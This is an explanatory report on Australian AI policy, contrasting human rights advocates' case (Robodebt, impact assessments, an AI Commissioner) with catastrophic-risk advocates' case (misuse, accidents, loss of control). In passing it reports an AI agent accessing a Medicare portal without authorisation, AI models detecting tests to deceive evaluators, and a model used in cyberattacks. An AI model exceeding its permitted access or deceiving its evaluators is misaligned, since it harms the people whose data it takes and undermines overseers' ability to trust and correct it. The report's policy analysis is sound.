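# Human rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates in Australian AI policy

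## Who are the two groups, and what do they disagree about?

Australia has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and online safety laws apply to AI much as they do to any other technology, and since 2023 the federal government and the Senate have repeatedly consulted the public on whether those laws are enough. Two groups have used these consultations to press for more regulation. Human rights advocates base their case mainly on privacy, equality, fair process and other recognised rights, and they point mostly to harms that have already happened. Catastrophic-risk advocates base theirs mainly on the chance of mass-casualty or civilisation-wide harm from an accident, deliberate misuse or an AI system that its makers can no longer control.

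### The organisations

The Australian Human Rights Commission is a public body that Parliament created with a 1986 Act. It has functions under four federal discrimination laws and sets its priorities independently of the government. It investigates and conciliates individual complaints, reviews laws, and makes submissions to parliamentary inquiries. Lorraine Finlay, a former state prosecutor and law academic, became Human Rights Commissioner in November 2021 and still held the post in July 2026. The Commission's *Human Rights Commissioner* page lists technology among the areas of work she leads.

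Edward Santow was Human Rights Commissioner before her. He left in September 2021 for a chair at the University of Technology Sydney (University of Technology Sydney, 2021), where he and Nicholas Davis founded the Human Technology Institute as part of the university. Ed Husic, then the federal industry minister, launched it on 18 October 2022 (University of Technology Sydney, 2022). Santow and Davis direct the institute with Sally Cripps. According to its *Our team* page, it has partners in federal and state government, civil society and business. It has drafted a model law on facial recognition and runs a programme on how companies should govern their own AI, so it works more closely with industry than a campaign group usually would.

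Digital Rights Watch, the campaign group, is a registered charity founded in 2016. Its chair is Lizzie O'Shea, a human rights lawyer who specialises in public interest litigation. The group thanks "philanthropic, corporate and other major donors" on its *Support our work* page but does not name them.

The main organisation on the catastrophic-risk side is Good Ancestors, formerly Good Ancestors Policy. It too is a charity, and it described its purpose as reducing existential risk and improving humanity's long-term future in a 2023 submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, working partly on counter-terrorism, critical infrastructure and the COVID-19 response. Good Ancestors said in a 2025 appeal for donations that about 80 per cent of its effort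 goes to AI safety. Much of the rest goes to pandemics and other disasters.

Good Ancestors is more open than the others about its money. Open Philanthropy, an American funder whose focus areas include advanced AI, lists two recommended grants totalling $582,000 over two years on its page *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*. The British government's AI safety body paid for some of the charity's research. Good Ancestors wants no single donor to provide more than half its income, and the 2025 appeal was partly meant to keep it within that limit.

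Australians for AI Safety is a campaign that Good Ancestors coordinates. The announcement *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) describes its launch in July 2023, with a website and an open letter asking Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The campaign had help from organisers in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Many of them prioritise the long-term risks of AI. The campaign returned for the 2025 federal election with a second open letter and a scorecard of candidates' positions.

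The two groups are unequal in standing. A statutory commission and a university institute can expect ministers' attention, while Good Ancestors, a small charity, has to earn it. It has worked methodically to do so by meeting with officials and forming alliances with churches, unions and youth advocates.

### The sceptics of the extinction framing

A third group, in which academics are prominent, thinks human extinction is the wrong way to frame AI policy. This group overlaps with the human rights advocates, so the two are easily confused. Digital Rights Watch, which belongs to both, urged senators in its *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) not to be distracted by "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction". Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now, and it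 is a common reason for caring about extinction in particular.

A person can argue from human rights without taking any position on extinction. Finlay (2026), in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future*, argued only from equality, privacy, accountability and trust, and did not mention extinction. A person can also reject the extinction framing without being a human rights advocate. Taylor (2023) reported in *Fortune* on an international open letter, published in the same month that Australians for AI Safety began, whose more than 1,370 signatories denied that AI would end with "evil robot overlords" destroying humanity. The signatories included company founders and chief executives as well as academics, and someone who builds AI products may well agree with Digital Rights Watch that extinction is far-fetched but disagree with it about nearly everything else.

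Even a good argument against the extinction framing does not establish the case for rights-based law, which rests on other evidence and would not be weakened if that argument failed.

### Terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the failure of critical infrastructure. An existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. The best-known public statement of concern about existential risk from AI is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. People who reject that statement may still accept that AI could help someone cause a pandemic. Much of the confusion in the Australian debate comes from treating claims about catastrophic risk and existential risk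 as the same claim.

In its 2023 submission, Good Ancestors was most concerned about a pandemic. The group argued that the danger from terrorism depends on both intent and capability, so a tool that spreads capability raises the danger even if no more people want to do harm. As evidence, it cited a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with AI chatbots. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers unlikely to screen an order. This is alarming, but the students only gathered information, which is several difficult steps short of producing a working pathogen. The exercise also did not measure how much the chatbots added to what a determined student could have found elsewhere.

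Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a system's outputs, often inherited from its training data. Removing sensitive information from the data does not necessarily fix the bias. Digital Rights Watch gave the example of postcodes. A model that has no data on anyone's race can still discriminate by race if postcodes correlate closely enough with race.

Automated decision-making is the use of automated systems, with or without AI, in any part of a decision about a person. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which examined the subject in 2024, included systems that make the final decision, recommend one, guide an official through the relevant facts and law, or automate some of the fact-finding.

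Human rights advocates often cite the Australian example of Robodebt, the automated scheme the federal government used to pursue welfare recipients for supposed debts. In *Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’*, the Human Technology Institute's submission to a federal consultation, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) drew the lesson from the Royal Commission into Robodebt that many of the problems arose from how faulty technology and the public servants who built and ran the scheme worked together, rather than from either alone. Robodebt is strong evidence that automated government can harm people on a large scale. It is less direct evidence about modern AI, because a badly designed scheme can do damage without sophisticated software.

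A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Australian government documents use the term in roughly that sense, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Senate committee instead took its definition from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, and defined frontier models as general-purpose systems "with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security". Under the committee's definition, a model has to be dangerous to count as a frontier model, while the first definition leaves open whether frontier models are dangerous.

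### Main events, 2021 to 2026

- **March 2021:** The Australian Human Rights Commission completes its report *Human Rights and Technology*.
- **June 2023:** The Department of Industry, Science and Resources releases a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and invites submissions.
- **26 March 2024:** The Senate sets up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which receives 245 public submissions and holds six hearings before its November deadline.
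- **September 2024:** The Australian Government's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* proposes binding duties for high-risk AI.
- **25 November 2025:** Two ministers announce an Australian AI Safety Institute, to start work in early 2026 (MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025) carries the statement).
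- **December 2025:** The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) appears, without the mandatory guardrails.
- **15 July 2026:** The government establishes an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to design and legislate national AI standards.
- **10 November 2026:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces plans for an AI safety regulator.

### Four disagreements

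The groups disagree about which harms are likely, which are urgent, who should define "safety" and which institutions Australia should build. These questions are more independent of each other than they appear in the public argument. For example, someone might think an AI-assisted pandemic is quite likely and still want the next dollar spent on making welfare decisions fair.

Both groups accept that AI already causes harm, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Good Ancestors, in its 2023 submission, asked for restrictions on apps that generate fake nude images and for rules against election deepfakes. Digital Rights Watch could point to more than a decade of case studies of present harms. An unprecedented disaster has no case studies, so catastrophic-risk advocates have to extrapolate from partial evidence, such as the classroom exercise, and from the testimony of AI researchers.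 They have been fairly candid about this, asking the government in the July 2023 letter to deal with "uncertain but catastrophic risks" alongside known ones. They reason as people do when buying insurance, where a small chance of an enormous loss can justify more precaution than a certain but modest loss. Someone still has to show that the chance is more than negligible, and the sceptics do not accept that it is.

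A breach in 2026 has since added support for one of the disputed claims, that AI agents can act against their developers' intentions. ABC News reported that on 18 June an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into a Medicare statistics portal and took information without authorisation, and that the company did not tell the government until September. The Good Ancestors submission had included "rogue AI" as a heading in 2023, and three years later the prime minister had to deal with a case of it. But the information has since become public, and the harm was far smaller than mass casualties, so the breach is little evidence of how bad the worst case would be.

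A danger that is years off may need attention now if the defence takes years to build, and Good Ancestors argued in 2023 that delay on current risks would leave the state more exposed to the larger ones that follow. For Finlay, the pressing cases are everyday decisions about whether a person gets a job interview, receives a service or is flagged as a risk. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland has suggested dividing the work. He said in Information Age's *Bravo! Australia to establish AI safety institute* that other parts of government were already focused on current AI risks, so the new institute needed a leader focused on frontier AI. This makes sense if those other parts of government are dealing with current risks adequately. Davis and colleagues judged in 2023 that Australia's efforts, mostly voluntary and led by industry, were nowhere near adequate, and anyone who thinks that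 is still true will see Noetel's proposal as a reason to go on neglecting current risks.

The disagreement over who may define "safety" begins with distrust of the AI companies. Digital Rights Watch warned that hype about AI, including pessimistic hype, serves companies that would profit from wide adoption under light regulation, and that the leaders of those companies mostly live outside Australia and hold different values. Good Ancestors did quote one such leader, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the risk of biological attacks. But in the same submission it asked for developers to be held liable for unpredictable behaviour, and for new frontier models to be kept out of New South Wales until their developers could show that such behaviour was highly unlikely. AI companies would be unlikely to want these rules, which suggests Good Ancestors was not simply repeating their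 talking points.

A disagreement about where the danger lies underlies the distrust. Davis and colleagues think it lies mainly in how AI is used. An AI system that helps a company guess at consumer tastes carries little risk, while one that helps a judge decide on bail may send someone to jail, so they think the law should generally bind the people and organisations responsible for such decisions rather than the technology itself. Good Ancestors Policy wanted governments to add a "second axis" for the risk of the system itself, apart from any particular use. On this view, a model able to help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone has decided what to do with it. Both can be right about their own examples, because rules for bail decisions would do nothing about the pathogen, and testing a frontier model for biological knowledge would not have stopped Robodebt.

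The two groups therefore favour different reforms. Digital Rights Watch put a federal Human Rights Act first and the Human Technology Institute proposed an independent AI Commissioner, while Australians for AI Safety campaigned for a national institute to work on the safety of advanced AI. Noetel wanted that institute's leader to have "credibility in Silicon Valley". But organisations in both groups have called for an Australian AI Act, the Human Technology Institute in August 2023 and Australians for AI Safety in its 2025 election letter.

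## What do the human rights advocates ask for, and on what grounds?

Human rights advocates usually name a right that Australia has accepted, describe how AI can infringe it, point to a gap in Australian law and propose a remedy. The rights come mostly from two United Nations treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Australia has ratified both, but a person cannot enforce a treaty in an Australian court unless Parliament has written it into law. By 2023, when the main submissions went in, Parliament had done so only in part, through discrimination and privacy laws, and had passed no general Human Rights Act. An AI system could therefore infringe a treaty right without breaking any Australian law.

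### Robodebt, step by step

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. A computer compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with the tax office's records. It treated a discrepancy as undeclared income and generated a debt notice.

The main flaw was income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year, so the scheme spread the year's income evenly across its 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January. Averaging would show $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

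Mortgage Business, a trade publication, put the unlawful Robodebt debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than $750 million of that from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims. The government that issued it had promised the inquiry at an election and blamed its predecessor for the scheme. Kathleen Madgwick told the Royal Commission that her son Jarrad took his own life hours after learning of a $2,000 debt.

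The Royal Commission held 46 days of hearings (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023) and reported on 7 July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful. The report made 57 recommendations and included a sealed chapter referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution (Tasmanian Times, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). The Royal Commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

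The right at stake was the right to social security, in article 9 of the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights. The Australian Human Rights Commission had already raised it with a Senate committee examining the scheme. The government infringed the right by demanding money that many people did not owe, and the errors fell hardest on people who were already poor or vulnerable.

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, so Australian law already prohibited what the government was doing, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. The advocates argue that the law lacked duties that would have applied earlier. These would have required the government to examine the scheme's effect on rights before starting it, tell people that a machine had played a part in the decision, and explain the calculation so that they could challenge it.

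The first of those duties is the human rights impact assessment, one of the advocates' most common proposals. An agency would have to complete one before using AI to make administrative decisions. The agency would consult the public, especially the people most likely to be affected, and check whether the system complied with Australia's human rights obligations and whether legislation authorised it. It would also check whether the system automated any decision that the law left to an official's discretion, and whether a human could review the results.

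An honest answer to the question about legislation would have stopped Robodebt. But officials who ignored legal advice might have ignored an assessment too, or written a favourable one. Public consultation makes that harder, because welfare lawyers and recipients could have explained what income averaging does to someone with irregular work. The Commission also wanted a public register of completed assessments, so that outsiders could notice when one was missing or evasive.

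### The 2021 report

Most of these proposals date from before the Royal Commission. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, set them out for the Australian Human Rights Commission after a three-year project led by Edward Santow. Fifteen of their 38 recommendations are about making technology accessible to people with disability, for example through captions, audio description and cheaper broadband.

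On AI, the report mainly covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Farthing and colleagues wanted stricter rules for government than for business. Legislation would require government agencies to carry out impact assessments, while companies would receive only encouragement and guidance. Both would have to notify people when AI had materially influenced a decision about them. People would also be entitled to have an independent tribunal reconsider any government decision made with AI.

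Two further recommendations address companies that might blame an AI system for their decisions. A company responsible for a decision would be presumed liable for it, however the decision was made. If a court ordered a company to produce information and the company could not comply because its system was too opaque, the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the information would have hurt the company's case. Companies could still use opaque systems, but relying on them would be legally risky.

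In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), Santow said the package included a moratorium on "black box" AI in decisions by corporations as well as government. The recommendations themselves are slightly narrower. They would stop the government from making administrative decisions it could not explain, but for companies they rely on liability, adverse inferences and more research into explainable AI.

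Human rights advocates ask for a moratorium on some uses of facial recognition and other biometric technology until governments pass laws with human rights safeguards. It would cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and other uses with a high risk to human rights, such as policing. People could still unlock their phones with their faces. The Commission explained the distinction in 2023 by comparing the results of an error. A phone that fails to recognise its owner is an annoyance, but police who rely on a false match may arrest an innocent person.

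### The case for an AI Commissioner

The 2021 report also proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office. The report's web page, *Human rights and technology* (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2021), uses both that name and "AI Commissioner" for the office.

The argument for the office begins with a shortage of expertise. Agencies and companies often do not know how existing law applies to AI. Regulators have to supervise organisations that are changing how they work, and legislators have to decide on new rules under pressure. One expert office could advise all of them more cheaply than building the same expertise in every regulator. It would also monitor how people use AI in Australia and overseas, and the law would require it to consider the effects on vulnerable and marginalised people.

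The proposed office would advise, train, monitor and issue guidance, but it could not fine a company or order an agency to switch a system off. This would make it easier to establish and less likely to duplicate the work of existing regulators. It would also leave the office dependent on others to act on its advice, which is a weakness given that officials disregarded good advice during Robodebt. The Commission also wanted this office, or another expert body, to audit all government decisions involving AI, and that is probably the best remedy. An independent audit of Robodebt in 2016 would have been much harder to suppress than an internal memo.

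The Human Technology Institute proposed an almost identical office in 2023. Two of the submission's three authors, Santow and Sophie Farthing, had worked on the 2021 report, so this was not an independent endorsement, as Davis and colleagues acknowledged. The Commission had also recorded strong support for such a body in its consultations with industry, regulators, academics and civil society.

### The Commission's submission of July 2023

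The Commission returned to these proposals on 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the Robodebt findings, when it answered the federal discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains 47 recommendations, many of them carried over from 2021. The same four steps underlie much of it:

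| Right | How AI may infringe it | Gap in the law | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Companies train models on personal data and can combine harmless scraps into an intimate profile | The Privacy Act protects people too little against AI and relies on their consent | Reform the Act and take the main burden off individuals |
| Freedom of thought | AI combined with brain-reading devices may reveal or alter thoughts | No law deals expressly with AI-driven neurotechnology | Review the law and the risks |
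| Equality | Software trained on a mostly male workforce's résumés marks down women | Discrimination law is difficult to apply to complex automated systems | Fund guidelines on complying with discrimination law |
| Freedom from arbitrary arrest | Police act on a false facial match | No law specifically regulates facial recognition | Legislate, with a moratorium until then |

The privacy argument is the most fully developed. Privacy law traditionally relies on people to read the terms and choose. The Commission cited research on the "privacy paradox", in which people keep using a service even though they know and dislike its risks. It reasoned that they often have no real alternative, because every competing service has similar terms or their work requires the product, so it did not take their continued use as a sign of indifference. The Commission therefore pointed to models that would place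 duties on companies, such as a duty to act in the customer's best interests, like the one that binds some financial advisers.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer instead of checking it. The Commission thought it had "likely" played a role in Robodebt. That caution is appropriate, because officials who had received warnings about legality had other reasons for carrying on. Automation bias matters mainly because governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop" as a safeguard, and a human who approves whatever the computer recommends adds little protection. The Commission wanted the people in this role to be trained to question the results.

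The Commission was much more speculative about neurotechnology. It described an experiment in which volunteers listened to a recording inside a brain scanner while an AI system turned their brain activity into text. The system got most of the words wrong but kept the gist. The Commission also described a brain implant that made mice eat again whether or not they wanted to, and asked whether similar technology might one day manipulate people. It discussed fears of "mind control" and recommended a review of the law. Human rights advocates, then, sometimes reason from harms that have not yet happened. The evidence in this case was fairly thin, but a review is a modest request and seems proportionate to it.

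The Commission's section on misinformation shows that rights-based arguments can support regulation but can also count against it. AI makes it cheap to run fake accounts and produce false images. The Commission cited a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, after which the Dow Jones index fell 85 points in four minutes. It wanted a permanent government taskforce against online manipulation, and compulsory reporting by social media companies. But it warned that nobody, including the taskforce, should become the sole judge of truth, and it questioned whether the government's draft misinformation bill would restrict free expression too much.

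In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted the new AI Safety Commissioner to develop the impact assessment tool for the private sector, but by 2023 it thought that waiting for that office to be set up would take too long. It asked for an AI-specific law to fill any gaps left after governments updated existing laws, and gave the European Union's proposed AI Act as one example. In September it made a similar case to the United Nations. *Centring Human Rights in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked for binding national regulation in preference to self-regulation.

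The submission also covers many other topics, including chatbots that give children sexual advice, the electricity that AI uses, and virtual worlds. The Commission urged priority for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but otherwise gave ministers little help deciding which of the 47 recommendations to adopt first.

### The Human Technology Institute's submission of August 2023

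The institute's submission, dated 9 August 2023, is shorter and easier to turn into a programme of work. Davis and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Adopt a national strategy for regulating AI.
2. Take stock of the reforms that earlier official reviews had proposed, and prioritise them.
3. Look for gaps in the law where AI presents an especially significant risk of harm.
4. Establish an AI Commissioner.
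5. Develop an assurance framework for the private sector.
6. Pass an Australian AI Act to tie the other reforms together.

An assurance framework is a structured way for an organisation to check a system and give outsiders evidence that it has managed the risks. The model was the New South Wales framework, under which government agencies had to assess their own AI projects and an external committee scrutinised those worth more than $5 million. The institute was reviewing that framework at the time and building similar processes for businesses. It also suggested that an independent body "such as HTI" could do the stocktake. It therefore stood to gain work from some of its proposals, though they may still be good ones.

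The institute prefers technology-neutral law, unlike people who want a comprehensive AI statute. A technology-neutral law prohibits an outcome, such as misleading a customer, whatever tool produced it. For example, the hotel booking site Trivago told customers that it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago. The Federal Court found that Trivago had misled customers under ordinary consumer law, and the company had to pay $44.7 million in penalties.

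Davis and colleagues therefore wanted the government to start with existing laws and improve enforcement where it was weak. It should fill real gaps with technology-neutral law where possible, and write rules for a particular technology only when neutral law would not work. They gave nuclear technology as the clearest case for specific rules, and facial recognition as a case connected to AI. Their AI Act would be a framework that defined key terms, set up the AI Commissioner and let a minister make more detailed rules. They advised against copying the text of the European Act but wanted Australians to have equivalent protection.

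The same preference follows from their view of AI as a "sociotechnical system", which also led them to read Robodebt as a failure of people and machines together. The people in such a system include the official who approves the software's output, as well as those who decided which problem to give it, paid for it, chose the supplier and were supposed to monitor the results. Davis and colleagues also included the people affected by important decisions. But the nuclear exception suggests that the institute accepted that a technology's own capabilities can sometimes be the problem.

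### What the two submissions leave out

Neither submission, including the Commission's endnotes, mentions human extinction, existential risk, humans losing control of AI, or the use of AI to cause mass casualties.

Some passages come close to discussing catastrophic risk. The Commission warned that a well-timed deepfake could distort decisions in a military or international crisis, for instance by showing soldiers committing war crimes and giving a pretext for a violent response. Such a response could kill many people, but the Commission was concerned with deception and did not discuss the possible scale. It also gave an example of a harmful product, reporting that the companion chatbot Replika had advised a journalist to "eliminate" someone who hated AI. It compared facial recognition with gene technology and aviation to show that governments regulate particular technologies when the risks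 are high.

The institute wrote that people and communities suffer "irreversible harm" when AI systems fail or are misused, and it listed threats to Australia's security among the possible effects on society. It did not elaborate on either point. The mention of nuclear technology is about how to draft laws, not about whether AI is as dangerous as a bomb.

The discussion paper asked which AI risks Australia's existing regulation failed to cover, so a respondent could have raised engineered pandemics. Neither body did, but neither called catastrophic risk exaggerated or a distraction, or asked the government to ignore it. The institute also said it had not yet settled its view on some of the paper's questions. Both bodies wrote about the subjects in which they had expertise, which may fully explain the omission.

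The institute's method could accommodate catastrophic risk. Davis and colleagues proposed treating a risk as serious if it was either severe or likely, and as more serious if it was both. An AI-assisted pandemic would therefore count as a serious risk even if it was unlikely. They also wanted to define risk by its effect on legally protected rights, and a pandemic would affect the right to life.

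### Finlay's "existential threat"

Two months before the Commission's submission, its Human Rights Commissioner published an article in *The Australian* about disinformation and the control of information, titled *‘Weaponised' AI an existential threat to truth, human rights* (Finlay, 2023). The "existential threat" was to people's ability to tell truth from fiction and to the freedoms of thought and expression that depend on it, not to humanity's survival.

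Her main image was the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, which rewrites the past to suit the ruling party. She argued that generative AI would give governments and propagandists a cheaper way to do something similar. Her examples included computer-generated newsreaders who spread pro-Chinese propaganda and a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his people to surrender. She also worried about censorship built into the tools, and cited draft Chinese rules that would require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

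Finlay did mention existential risk in the usual sense. She reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had just left Google, considered AI an existential threat to humanity, and that more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a pause in training advanced systems. She used both as evidence that the risks deserved attention, criticised neither, and then went straight to false information, bias and hate speech. The Commission's leader on technology therefore knew about the extinction argument in May 2023 and was willing to cite it, though the article does not show whether she agreed with it.

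### Does rights law come too late?

The main objection to the rights-based approach is that it addresses harm after it happens and one person at a time. A court or complaints body normally needs somebody who has suffered a wrong, knows about it and can prove the cause. AI makes these conditions harder to meet. For example, a job applicant may never learn that software rejected their application. The Commission cited an algorithm in American hospitals that used past health spending to estimate who needed extra care. Black patients had less to spend, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Patients who missed out could not have discovered this from their own treatment, and only a study of the algorithm exposed it. Robodebt was easier to detect because its victims received letters, but it still lasted more than four years.

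The advocates can reply that this describes lawsuits, which are only one way to protect rights. Much of what they ask for would apply before anyone suffers harm. An agency would complete its impact assessment before using a system, and the moratorium would hold back risky uses of facial recognition until a law governed them. The institute's model law on facial recognition would go further and prohibit any use assessed as high-risk, except for some policing and research, and for uses that human rights law could justify. Davis and colleagues favoured risk-based regulation partly because it manages uncertainty across whole systems instead of dealing with individual cases afterwards. The Commission has also proposed a Human Rights Act that would make public bodies consider rights earlier. According to InnovationAus' *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk*, the Commission suggested that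 this could have helped stop Robodebt.

This is a good reply where government makes the decisions, because Parliament can tell agencies what to do before they act, but it is weaker for business. In 2021 the Commission wanted only to encourage companies to carry out impact assessments. In July 2023 it wrote about requiring organisations that develop and train AI products to carry them out, but the formal recommendation that followed still covered only government departments and agencies.

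The reply is weakest against deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model. The impact assessment the Commission recommended starts with an organisation that plans to use AI for a known purpose. A terrorist seeking help with a pathogen would not complete one, although the model's developer could do so before release. If the Commission had turned its broader idea into a recommendation, and assessors had taken the right to life to include protection from such an attack, developers would have had to consider some of the same questions that Good Ancestors wanted them to answer.

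## What do the catastrophic-risk advocates ask for, and on what grounds?

Catastrophic-risk advocates ask the government to take preventive steps before there is proof of the harm they fear. They argue that AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to make it safe, and that some of the resulting failures would be irreversible. They also argue that such a failure would affect Australia wherever the developer was based, so they want the government to work with other countries on risks it cannot control alone.

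The claim about capabilities has the best evidence. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, explained in policy recommendations for Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit that a developer can make a model more capable by buying more chips and training a larger one, but making it safe takes research and new technology. Good Ancestors Policy compared this to being about to invent the supercar without having invented the airbag.

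Two cases illustrate the speed of change. In its 2023 submission to the New South Wales inquiry, Good Ancestors Policy described ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous user had built that year to be destructive. It looked for ways to obtain nuclear weapons and posted hateful messages on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and several of the intrusions succeeded, according to an email that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law.

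### The argument from irreversibility

Governments usually learn how to regulate from failures such as Robodebt. This works when a society can recover from the failure and correct its cause, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Good Ancestors Policy wrote that once rogue AI systems were operating in New South Wales, it "may be too late to avert widespread or catastrophic harm". Australians for AI Safety (2024) made the same point to a Senate inquiry, objecting that "lessons are learned only after something goes wrong".

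A government that waits to legislate can normally gather evidence and write a better law. Waiting is worth much less if the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

Permanence alone does not distinguish catastrophic risks from the harms that human rights advocates describe, because a death that follows a false debt notice is irreversible too. The argument for acting early must therefore rest on scale as well. Precautions can also cause deaths, for instance if a badly designed rule on biological research delays a vaccine. A good reason to act early does not by itself justify any particular measure, so each proposal still needs its own evidence that it would work.

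### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, in which a person deliberately uses it to do harm, or through an accident, in which a system does harm that nobody intended. In the more extreme case of loss of control, a system pursues goals that people do not want, and they cannot correct or stop it. Misuse and loss of control are worth distinguishing because the evidence for misuse is much better.

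In 2023, Good Ancestors Policy could already cite more than the classroom exercise as evidence that AI could be misused. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had used an AI system meant for finding new drugs to design toxic molecules instead. It proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data. The researchers needed very little time or specialised equipment to do this, though designing a molecule is still far from making and releasing it.

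Later evidence comes closer to the practical skills an attacker would need. In May 2026 Australians for AI Safety sent the federal agriculture minister an open letter on synthetic DNA. Its signatories cited a 2025 study in which an AI model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. This result is more worrying than a chatbot's list of pathogens because novices usually cannot troubleshoot laboratory work. However, the study was a question-and-answer test and did not measure whether anyone could complete the work in a laboratory. The signatories also cited AI systems that can write the genomes of viruses not previously seen in nature, but those viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people.

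The letter also draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories took it to confirm that general-purpose AI can now give "expert-level guidance" on developing biological and chemical weapons. According to a more cautious summary of the review in a February 2026 email, AI can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons. Either way, the risk is more serious than it was in 2023. But these findings are about what AI can tell someone, and how many people would try to start a pandemic remains unknown.

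In its 2023 submission, Good Ancestors Policy used a chatbot called Chai as its example of an accident. It blamed Chai for persuading a user to end his life, and used the case to show that a product with an ordinary purpose can behave in ways its makers did not plan. The Medicare breach of June 2026 is a more recent accident, and OpenAI's agent had much more freedom to act than a chatbot. By September a software engineering researcher at Monash University was commenting publicly on whether engineers can keep such agents within set limits at all (The AIMN's *Monash expert* (2026) carried the university's release). These cases support a forecast of catastrophe only if companies and governments connect similar agents to systems where a mistake could kill many people, which is plausible but depends on human decisions as much as on AI.

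Loss of control has the weakest evidence. Good Ancestors Policy discussed ChaosGPT under this heading, although a person had told the program to be destructive, which makes it closer to misuse. According to the February 2026 summary of Bengio's review, AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which lets them deceive the testers. That makes a good test result less reassuring, but it does not establish that a model would behave badly outside the test. The summary also reports that some researchers and company leaders consider loss of control a serious possibility that could end in human extinction, while others find it implausible. They disagree because they make different assumptions about what future systems will do and how people will use them.

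Company leaders have become more vocal about this. SBS News' *As world experts sound the alarm on AI, what will Australia do?* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for stronger safeguards, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed parts of his proposal. These leaders know more about unreleased models than almost anyone else, but they also have commercial reasons to influence the rules, so their agreement is useful but not independent evidence.

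### The open letter of July 2023

The letter with which Australians for AI Safety began its campaign was short and fairly modest. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* lists its four requests to Husic:

1. Recognise the catastrophic and existential risks from AI.
2. Address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside known ones.
3. Work with the global community on international governance.
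4. Support research into AI safety.

None of these would have put a new legal duty on any company. The campaign was mainly trying to get its subject onto the government's agenda, because the federal discussion paper of June 2023 had left it out.

Dynamic Business' *Aussie AI safety leaders rally for greater regulation and research* described the signatories as people and organisations from various fields of Australian AI expertise. One was Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence at Deakin University, who wanted AI laboratories to be more transparent and new models to be better understood before their wide release. Yanni Kyriacos, a campaigner who built startups for a living and organised for the AI safety movement, said in a draft letter to politicians that he had signed too. He added that the group had called for "an AI Commission (or similar body)". This sounds close to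 the AI Commissioner that human rights advocates wanted, but it is not among the four requests.

The campaign also helped people write their own submissions. About 50 had attended its workshops by the time the letter came out, and roughly 70 per cent of those who gave feedback thought they probably would not have made a submission otherwise.

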